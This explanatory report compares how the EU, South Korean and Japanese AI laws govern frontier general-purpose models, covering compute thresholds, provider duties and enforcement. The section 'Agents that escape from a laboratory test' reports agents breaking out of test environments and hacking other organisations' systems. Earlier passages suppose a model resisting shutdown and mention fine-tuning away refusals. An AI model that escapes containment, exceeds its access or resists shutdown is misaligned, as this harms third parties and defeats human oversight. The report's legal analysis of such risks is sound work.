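# How the EU, South Korea and Japan regulate frontier general-purpose AI models

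## The three laws and who administers them

The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have a general law on artificial intelligence in force. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and Japan's AI Promotion Act from 2025, while South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Much of their content concerns other subjects, such as hiring software, labels on synthetic video, research funding or data centres. All three also apply to some extent to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, but their approaches differ sharply. The EU puts binding duties on the companies that develop such models, South Korea puts safety duties on systems trained with an extremely large amount of computation, and Japan relies on guidance.

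### General-purpose models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes general-purpose models similarly and includes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, among the products built on them.

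This generality makes the models hard to regulate. A law on medical devices can specify the use and the harm. But a model that writes code, answers chemistry questions and operates a web browser has no single use, and its developer cannot foresee most of its uses on the day of release. A legislature that wants to put duties on the most dangerous models needs a way to identify them early.

The usual way is to look at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, a computer feeds text through the model, measures how far the model's predictions are off, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to shrink the error. For each token of text, a token being a word or part of one, this takes about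 six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. That gives a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for South Korea's safety duties. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second but average 40% of that in practice, they reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. South Korea's draft safety guidelines of September 2025 allowed theoretical estimates, statistical methods and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

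Recital 111 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, treats training compute, counted in operations, as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Compute is also more practical to use than capability tests, because a developer knows the approximate figure before training begins, whereas tests come later and their results depend on how skilfully someone runs them.

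Training compute is only a rough approximation of capability, and it gets worse with time. Better algorithms and data produce the same capability from fewer operations, so increasingly strong models fall below a fixed threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which can improve its answers a good deal. People can also disagree about what to count. South Korea's draft rules of August 2026 counted all training-related computation, including data preparation and later fine-tuning, but let developers exclude operations that did not materially contribute to better performance. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained that the draft did not define a material contribution. BSA also sits on an expert group that the South Korean government set up in March 2026 to review the AI Basic Act, and it expects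 the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two sets of rules that are easy to confuse. The better-known set regulates AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* sorts these systems into four levels of risk, from "minimal or no risk" to "unacceptable", where the Act bans nine practices such as social scoring. The level just below the bans, "high-risk", covers uses like scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A frontier model is not "high-risk" merely because it is powerful.

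Frontier models fall under Chapter V of the Act, which regulates general-purpose models themselves. Article 53 requires every provider, meaning the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

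Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Korean AI Safety Institute's announcement of a Korean-language guide to the EU rules (인공지능안전연구소, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111 of the Act. The duties were legally binding during the first year, but the power to enforce them did not start until 2 August 2026.

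A week before that date, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, according to the legal-information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The omnibus did not roll back any rules already in force. These included Chapter V, which had applied for almost a year, so the delay affects high-risk uses such as exam-scoring software but not frontier models.

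The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, so a developer deals with one supervisor for its models instead of 27 national ones. National authorities enforce the rules on many AI systems, but the AI Office takes over when the same company supplies both the system and its underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Office among the effects of the omnibus.

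The AI Office can require providers to hand over documents and answer questions, and providers that don't comply can be fined. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, which has also appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser. The Office runs a confidential channel for people who work with a provider and want to report a violation, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels matter because much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model is known only inside the company that made it.

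### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026, together with the Enforcement Decree that fills in its details. Its full title, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* in the English translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, broadly reflects its two purposes. A long chapter on building up the industry includes articles on data centres, start-ups and skilled workers, and is followed by a chapter on ethics and trust that contains the duties (Korea Legislation Research Institute outline, 2026).

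The Assembly amended the act before it took effect. Part of the amendment applied from 22 January 2026, and the government scheduled the rest for 21 July. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the amendment covers, among other things, public-sector use of AI and support for people who have difficulty using it.

The chapter on trust contains three groups of duties. Article 31 requires operators to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output. Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact AI", meaning systems in sensitive fields such as health care, energy and hiring, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. The article relevant to frontier models is Article 32, which applies to what lawyers usually call high-performance AI systems. It requires their operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a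 way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the government.

South Korean rules have four levels, so reading Article 32 alone is not enough to learn how to comply with it. The act states the duty, and the decree determines which systems the duty covers. Ministerial notices, which rank below the decree, specify what an operator must document and by when. Non-binding guidelines, at the lowest level, provide methods, examples and forms.

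For frontier models, the third link, the safety notice, was still a draft on 24 August 2026. The government had published the first draft in September 2025, and BSA was now asking it to hold the notice back until the expert group had finished its review. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* records that the government released the guidelines on the day the act took effect. Operators therefore had a binding duty to manage risk but only non-binding advice on how to do so. This is awkward for the regulator as well as for companies, because it is harder to show that someone has broken such a general duty.

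The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers the act. According to Cooley, a US law firm, MSIT can issue corrective orders, including orders to suspend a service that threatens safety, and can fine those who violate them or refuse an inspection. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. That exception would presumably cover a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, but only after people had been harmed. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that is very likely to cause a catastrophe but has not yet done so.

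A presidential council sets national AI strategy. The Korean AI Safety Institute, which has its own article in the act, evaluates risks and develops standards, but the ministry holds the powers to give orders and impose fines. The institute opened in November 2024. Ahead of its second anniversary, its director gave an interview to the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), published as *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*.

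### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. The English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has only 28 articles, most of which set out what the government must do. The act sets no compute threshold, creates no category of especially dangerous models and contains no penalties. Japanese lawyers call this kind of statute a fundamental law, meaning one that lays down policy and leaves concrete rules to later legislation. Article 10 expressly provides for such legislation.

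Two documents give the act most of its present content. Article 13 directs the government to issue guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, which it did on 19 December 2025. Article 18 calls for a Basic Plan, which the government approved on 23 December and intends to revise at least once a year. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* summarises the guidelines as recommending that companies take a risk-based approach, involve the people affected, manage AI over its whole life cycle and respond quickly as risks change. The Basic Plan is mainly meant to help Japan catch up with comparable countries, which the government believes it has lagged behind in both investment and adoption.

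Japan's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 totaled 502.7 billion yen, of which 455.9 billion was for strengthening the country's capacity to develop AI and 1.1 billion was for AI governance. This split also fits the name of the act, though it is only weak evidence of priorities because computing infrastructure costs far more than guidelines do.

The AI Strategic Headquarters administers all this. It has political weight, because the Prime Minister chairs it and every other cabinet minister is a member, but it lacks legal power over companies. Article 25 lets it request documents and explanations from public bodies and, when it finds this particularly necessary, "ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone else. A developer that declines faces no penalty under the act.

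The Japan AI Safety Institute has no coercive powers either. The government created it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and Morrison Foerster says it develops evaluation methods, standards and guidance. The institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) states that Japan promotes AI safety mainly through soft law, especially guidelines, while the government considers whether regulation is needed.

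### Binding duties, duties to make efforts and voluntary guidance

A binding duty requires a result or a definite action, and an authority can find that a company has breached it. Article 55 of the EU's Act and Article 32 of South Korea's both impose such duties. A company that ignores a binding duty is breaking the law even when no penalties apply, as in the EU's first year and South Korea's grace period.

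A duty to make efforts, or effort duty, requires a company only to try, so a company that makes a serious attempt and fails has still complied. Even a half-hearted attempt would be hard to fault. South Korea, for example, requires operators of high-impact AI to make efforts to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights before they build it into a product.

Voluntary guidance creates no legal duty, but it can shape what companies do. In August 2026 the South Korean government adopted explicitly non-binding AI ethics principles that are meant to be the basis for later guidelines in each sector, as the forum post *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026) explains. Japan's December 2025 guidelines and the EU's Code of Practice are also voluntary. Following the Code is one way for providers to show that they comply with Chapter V.

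Article 7 of the Japanese act, its main provision on private companies, does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* calls the obligations in it limited. Companies must endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, which is an effort duty concerned with adoption rather than safety. The article also provides that they "must cooperate" with government measures, which is the language of a binding duty. At present, though, the measures a developer would meet are mostly guidelines, guidance and advice. It is unclear what failing to cooperate with advice would mean, and the act attaches no consequence to it. If a later statute created stricter measures, the duty to cooperate could require much more of companies.

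These distinctions matter most when a developer does not want to do what safety requires. Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, or one that resists its operators' attempts to shut it down. What could each law make the developer do?

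## Models, systems and unreleased models

Each of the three laws can bind the developer only if it covers the dangerous model or a product built on it. The laws differ in what they cover and in when in a model's life their duties start. The starting point matters a great deal for frontier models, because developers test and use their strongest models before they sell them, and may never sell some. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

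### What each law regulates

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it inside other software. An AI system combines a model with an interface, instructions and sometimes tools such as a web browser. ChatGPT is a system, and companies can build thousands of other systems on the same model.

The EU's AI Act defines models and systems separately. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The duties in Chapter V apply to general-purpose AI models. An agent is typically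 a system built on such a model, and the European Commission's published answers on the Act say that the two definitions are sufficient to cover agents.

South Korea's act defines an AI system in much the same way but has no separate definition of a model. Article 32 puts its duties on operators of AI systems whose training took more computation than the decree's threshold. This wording is a little odd, since developers train the model. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objected to it when the government published its draft decree in 2025. It argued that applying the threshold to systems mixes up the computation for training, fine-tuning and deployment, and forces companies to reassess the same model for every system they build on it. CCIA wanted the ministry to count only base models and to exclude fine-tuned ones. A decree could hardly have done that, because the act itself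 refers to systems.

Japan's act uses a broader term than either. Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" as the technology needed to artificially reproduce human intellectual abilities, such as inference and judgment, and the technology of information systems that use it to turn input into output. Models and systems both fit this definition. The broad definition adds little burden for companies because the act attaches few duties to it.

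### When one company trains the model and another builds the product

Suppose company A trains a frontier model and company B builds a tutoring app on it. Under the EU's Act, A is the provider of the model and must meet the Chapter V duties, including those on systemic risk if the model is capable enough. A must also give B enough technical information to understand what the model can and cannot do. B is the provider of a system and must meet the Act's requirements for that kind of system. If the app also scores exams, the high-risk rules will apply to it from December 2027. This division is sensible for catastrophic risks because B normally reaches the model through an online interface and cannot inspect the training data or change the weights, so it cannot find out whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

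Europeans might be able to use A's model only through B's app. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) still treat A as the provider, even if A supplied the model to B outside the EU, unless A has clearly and unequivocally excluded the use of its model on the EU market. If A has done so and B builds the model into a product for that market anyway, B becomes the provider of the model. B would then have duties that it probably could not carry out, such as documenting how A trained the model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

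South Korea's act distinguishes less clearly between A and B. Article 2(7) defines an "AI business operator" as either a developer, which "develops and provides" AI, or a company that uses a developer's AI to offer products or services. Article 32 applies to operators in general, so on its wording both A and B could owe the safety duties for the tutoring app. CCIA complained that the draft decree used the term too broadly and left it unclear which company had to do what. The draft addressed this problem for high-impact AI by treating the second company as compliant if the developer had already taken the required measures and the second company did not significantly change the system's functions. A similar rule for Article 32 would put the duty on the company that can carry it out.

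The Korean act applies to foreign developers even if they sell through a local partner, because Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign operator without a local address must also appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists these as total annual revenue over 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services over 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea. A developer that sells only to other companies may have few users of its own, but the largest developers would still meet the total revenue threshold.

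In Japan there is little need to decide which company is responsible, because Article 7 covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services using AI, or to use AI in their business. A and B both have the same general duty to cooperate with government measures.

### Open weights that other people modify

Some developers publish their models' weights (parameters) so that anyone can download and change them. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a model on new data, can give it new skills or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. This raises the question of who is responsible for the altered model.

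Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for such models, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Recital 109 limits the company's duties to the modification, so the company would add to the existing documentation instead of rewriting it.

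Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. For an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier becomes a provider only after using more than 10^25 FLOP. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with one trillion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of that amount. Yet a run of this size, or a much smaller one, may be enough to remove a model's refusals, and the person who does this owes no duties under Chapter V.

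The original developer remains a provider, and Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the use of its model. For open-weight models, this should include the foreseeable risk that people will remove the safeguards. The assessment has to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The one-third rule is reasonable for the thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because the computation needed to make a model more dangerous bears little relation to the computation needed to train it.

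In South Korea, by contrast, a small company that offers a lightly modified version of a very large open model may be operating a high-performance AI system, with the full duties of Article 32. The draft rules count fine-tuning as training compute, and the company would be covered if the original model's compute also counts towards the fine-tuned system's total. This is one reason CCIA wanted fine-tuned models left out. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free would probably fall outside both laws, because the Korean definition covers only those engaged in AI-related business and the EU's depends on supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

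### When duties begin

The central concept in the EU is "placing on the market", which Article 3(9) defines as first making a model or system available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering a model through an online interface, publishing its weights for download and putting it inside a chatbot all count. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that it does not matter where the provider is based.

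A system can also fall under the Act when a company "puts it into service", which means supplying it to someone for first use, or for the company's own use in the EU. Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on models and systems before either event. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Taken alone, these provisions suggest that Chapter V does not apply to a frontier model until its release.

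Other parts of the law fit that reading less well. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. Recital 114 expects providers to evaluate such models before first placing them on the market, so that duty must presumably begin before release.

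Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission repeated this to a journalist in September 2026, saying that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply from the start of that run until the model's retirement.

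On this view, if a provider has one version of a model on the market and is testing a stronger version from the same pre-training run, the two are legally one model, and the duties already apply. A new pre-training run produces a new model, and whether the duties apply to it before release depends on how to reconcile the Commission's account of the life cycle with Article 2(8). A cautious reading would be that release triggers the duties, but that a provider can satisfy them only if it began assessing the model's risks during training. A company that never releases the model would then never owe them.

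South Korea's Article 32 covers risks throughout an AI system's life, and the act exempts only certain AI for defence or national security, with no general exemption for research. The word "provides" in the act's definition of a developer helps determine when the law starts to apply, as "placing on the market" does in Europe. Japan's Article 7 has no comparable starting point and covers even companies that only intend to develop a product.

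### A model used only inside the company

A developer might decide that its best model is too dangerous or too valuable to sell, and use it only to write code and design the next model. This internal deployment carries its own risks, because the model may have access to the developer's computing clusters and security systems, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Pistillo argues that the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company uses only internally. To be useful to staff, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, so the company has to integrate it into an AI system. Supplying that system for the company's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Chapter V would then apply even without a sale. Pistillo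 also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would cover the weaker technology and exempt the stronger.

There are several obstacles. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could invoke this exception for a model that does only research, but it would probably be hard to defend for a model that writes most of the code for the company's products.

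The exemption for scientific research is probably narrower than it sounds, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. To tell the two apart, Pistillo borrows a test of scale and purpose from the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under this test, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, but using a frontier model to improve a company's training methods would be product development. Pistillo admits that the test is imperfect, since some pure science, such as the work at CERN, is very large in scale.

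Geography is probably the hardest obstacle to applying the Act to internal use. The Act covers a company's own use of a system "in the Union", so a Californian developer could avoid that provision by keeping a model from its European staff. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which might include a developer that shares the model's research results with its Paris office, but not one that shares nothing. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal deployment but that the question remains open. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

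South Korea's definition leaves a similar gap. A company that develops AI but does not provide it to anyone is not a developer under Article 2(7). But most frontier companies provide other models, which makes them operators, and Article 32 does not expressly limit their duties to the systems they sell. The ministry would still need to show an effect on the Korean market or Korean users. Japan's Article 7 explicitly covers internal business use, but requires only cooperation.

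### Agents that escape from a laboratory test

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office later sent both companies requests for information, and a dispute began over whether the Act applied at all. The lawyers' case against the Commission has four premises:

1. Chapter V applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market.
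2. Article 2(8) excludes testing that takes place before a model's release.
3. The agents acted during such testing.
4. An escape is neither placing on the market nor putting into service, because the company has not supplied the agent to anyone.

If all four hold, the Act did not apply to the tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and those of an unnamed Commission official. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform with customers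 in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it is not a legal basis for it. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act has no rule that brings a model into scope because it has affected the EU market. Market effects are part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which describes the harm that providers must guard against. South Korea's Article 4 does contain the kind of rule the Commission needs.

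Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. He pointed out that EU product liability law lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they lost control of a product against their will. For AI, he said, the question is whether that defence should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

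*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which suggests another possible way around the second premise. But the Act uses that phrase for temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody has planned such a trial when an agent breaks out of a simulated environment.

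The duty to assess risk gives the Commission a better argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). This argument works even if an escape does not count as a release. It relies on Article 55's reference to risks from development and on the view that the duties apply from the pre-training run onwards. It is strongest if the agent ran on a version of a model already on the market, because the testing then did not come before that model's release and the third premise fails. For a model from a new pre-training run, the Commission would have to persuade a court that Article 55 prevails over the plain exclusion in Article 2(8).

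This argument is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance about the testing phase, because any failure to assess the risk happened before the agent escaped. Both positions can hold if the Commission believes that the duty exists throughout testing but intends to enforce it only when something goes wrong outside the test environment. But under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to such testing, which goes further than a promise not to enforce it.

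The Commission seems to have already acted on the broader view. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report, required by the Act, about an earlier escape in May. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) likewise conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. In early December 2026 the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

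If an agent escaped from a test abroad and broke into a Korean company's systems, its developer would have a weaker argument that South Korea's act does not apply, because the act covers foreign conduct that affects the Korean market and has no exemption for testing. The ministry would still have to show that the developer was an operator and that the system exceeded the compute threshold. Under Japan's act, the government could investigate such an incident and ask the developer to cooperate, even if the model had never been on sale.

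## Which models are caught

A law that covers a developer may apply its safety duties only to the developer's most capable models. The EU and South Korea both use training compute to identify those models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. In South Korea, operators owe safety duties under Article 32 only for systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meet two further criteria. Japan has no category of this kind.

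### The EU test and the presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's underlying test is capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 calls for judging this with technical tools such as benchmarks, but it doesn't specify a benchmark or score.

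This makes the test relative. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the set of covered models may change because the state of the art advances and society may adapt to more advanced models. A model that ranked among the best in 2024 might no longer count as having high-impact capabilities in 2026, even though it can still do everything it could before. That is sensible if defences have improved, but it is less reassuring for a danger such as help with making a pathogen, where the harm depends on what the model can do rather than how it compares with its competitors.

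Because capability is hard to judge from outside, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, this total includes computation from all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces, still has the 10^25 figure, so the omnibus did not change it.

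A run of this size is expensive, but a large company can easily afford it. On chips that average 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for an assumed $2 an hour each, it would cost around $14 million, and a run at South Korea's threshold around $140 million.

The Commission can change the figure without a new statute. When the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art, Article 51(3) directs it to amend them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold because they make small training runs more dangerous. But more efficient hardware lets more companies exceed the existing threshold, which might justify raising it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

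### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters more in practice. According to the Act's recitals, which the law firm Pinsent Masons cites, training takes considerable planning, so providers can know in advance that a model will cross the threshold.

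Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips of the same speed. The run would pass the 10^25 threshold on its third day and finish after nearly five months. If the developer waited until the run had crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, about four months of training would still remain. That is early enough for the Commission to ask what the developer intends to test, although it is still disputed which duties apply to a model before its release.

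The provider can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2) by submitting arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model stays in the category. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the provider must base this argument on the model's capabilities. A promise that the model will refuse dangerous requests would presumably not be enough, since refusals are a safeguard and show little about what the model could do without them.

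The argument should be easiest to make for a developer that used a lot of computation inefficiently or trained an unusually narrow model. It should also get easier as the best models improve. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might fall well short of the best models of late 2026, and its provider could use benchmark results to show this. But the burden of proof is on the provider, and Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the test, so filing arguments alone does not seem to suspend the duties.

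A model can also be classified as a systemic-risk model, with all the duties that creates for the company, even if the Commission has never issued a decision naming it. Article 52(6) separately requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

### Designation below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission bring in a model that the presumption misses. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

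- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, taking account of the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
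- the number of registered end users

The criteria about reach take into account how widely a model is used, which compute cannot measure. A mediocre model with a vast number of users might have a large impact when it fails. The criteria about autonomy and tools are more useful for identifying a small but dangerous model, because they let the Commission consider what the model does once a developer has turned it into an agent.

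A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but no earlier than six months after the decision and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. This keeps a provider from contesting the same decision every few weeks, but it also means a mistaken designation could last for half a year.

Designation works only if someone notices the model first. Providers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but to identify a model below that threshold, the Commission would usually need published evaluations, a complaint or an alert from the panel. In theory, a provider must also notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if its capabilities match the frontier, because Article 51(1)(a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities and the compute presumption is only one way to establish them. But there is no official benchmark or score, so a provider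 that would rather not notify can easily conclude that its model falls slightly short.

### South Korea's three criteria

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act refers to cumulative training compute and leaves the threshold to the Enforcement Decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP or more. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had set the same level for reporting duties in the United States. Before the act took effect, MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The government revised the decree in July 2026, but the changes that MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists concern matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, and BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 in August.

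Some English descriptions get the unit wrong. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, and so does Eichen. That unit measures a machine's speed, whereas the threshold is for the total computation used in training. Reaching that speed would take 100 billion chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, so no model would meet the threshold.

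Besides meeting the compute threshold, a system must use state-of-the-art AI technology and risk having a broad and significant effect on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights. Most of the evidence indicates that a system must meet all three criteria. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a Korean law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, lists them as cumulative. Eichen says the same about the final decree and the guidelines, as does BSA about the August 2026 position.

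Two sources contain wording that conflicts with the cumulative reading, under which a system must meet all three criteria. Baker Botts described the 2025 drafts as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would have given the ministry a designation power like the Commission's. BSA states that all three criteria apply but later in the same submission writes, probably as shorthand, that AI trained above the threshold counts as covered. The cumulative reading also fits the act better, since Article 32 refers to training compute and gives the ministry no separate power to designate systems below the threshold.

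The extra criteria narrow the law and may make it harder to enforce. Whether a system uses state-of-the-art technology is a matter of judgement, and the answer changes as newer systems appear. A developer could argue that last year's model no longer qualifies even though it is still on sale. In the EU the same developer would have to overcome a presumption. In South Korea the operator first decides whether its system qualifies, and the ministry would presumably have to show that the decision was wrong.

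The risk criterion looks easier to satisfy. BSA notes that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property, and a chatbot with millions of users could plausibly affect several of these on a large scale. BSA quotes the criterion as "life, physical safety *and* fundamental rights", while Eichen uses "or". A strict reader of the "and" version might require an effect on all three, but a model that could help cause a deadly epidemic would meet even that test.

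*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government used the decree to delay the law's consequences and minimise its reach. The criteria for frontier systems fit that argument because they can only exclude systems from the already very small group that meets the compute threshold.

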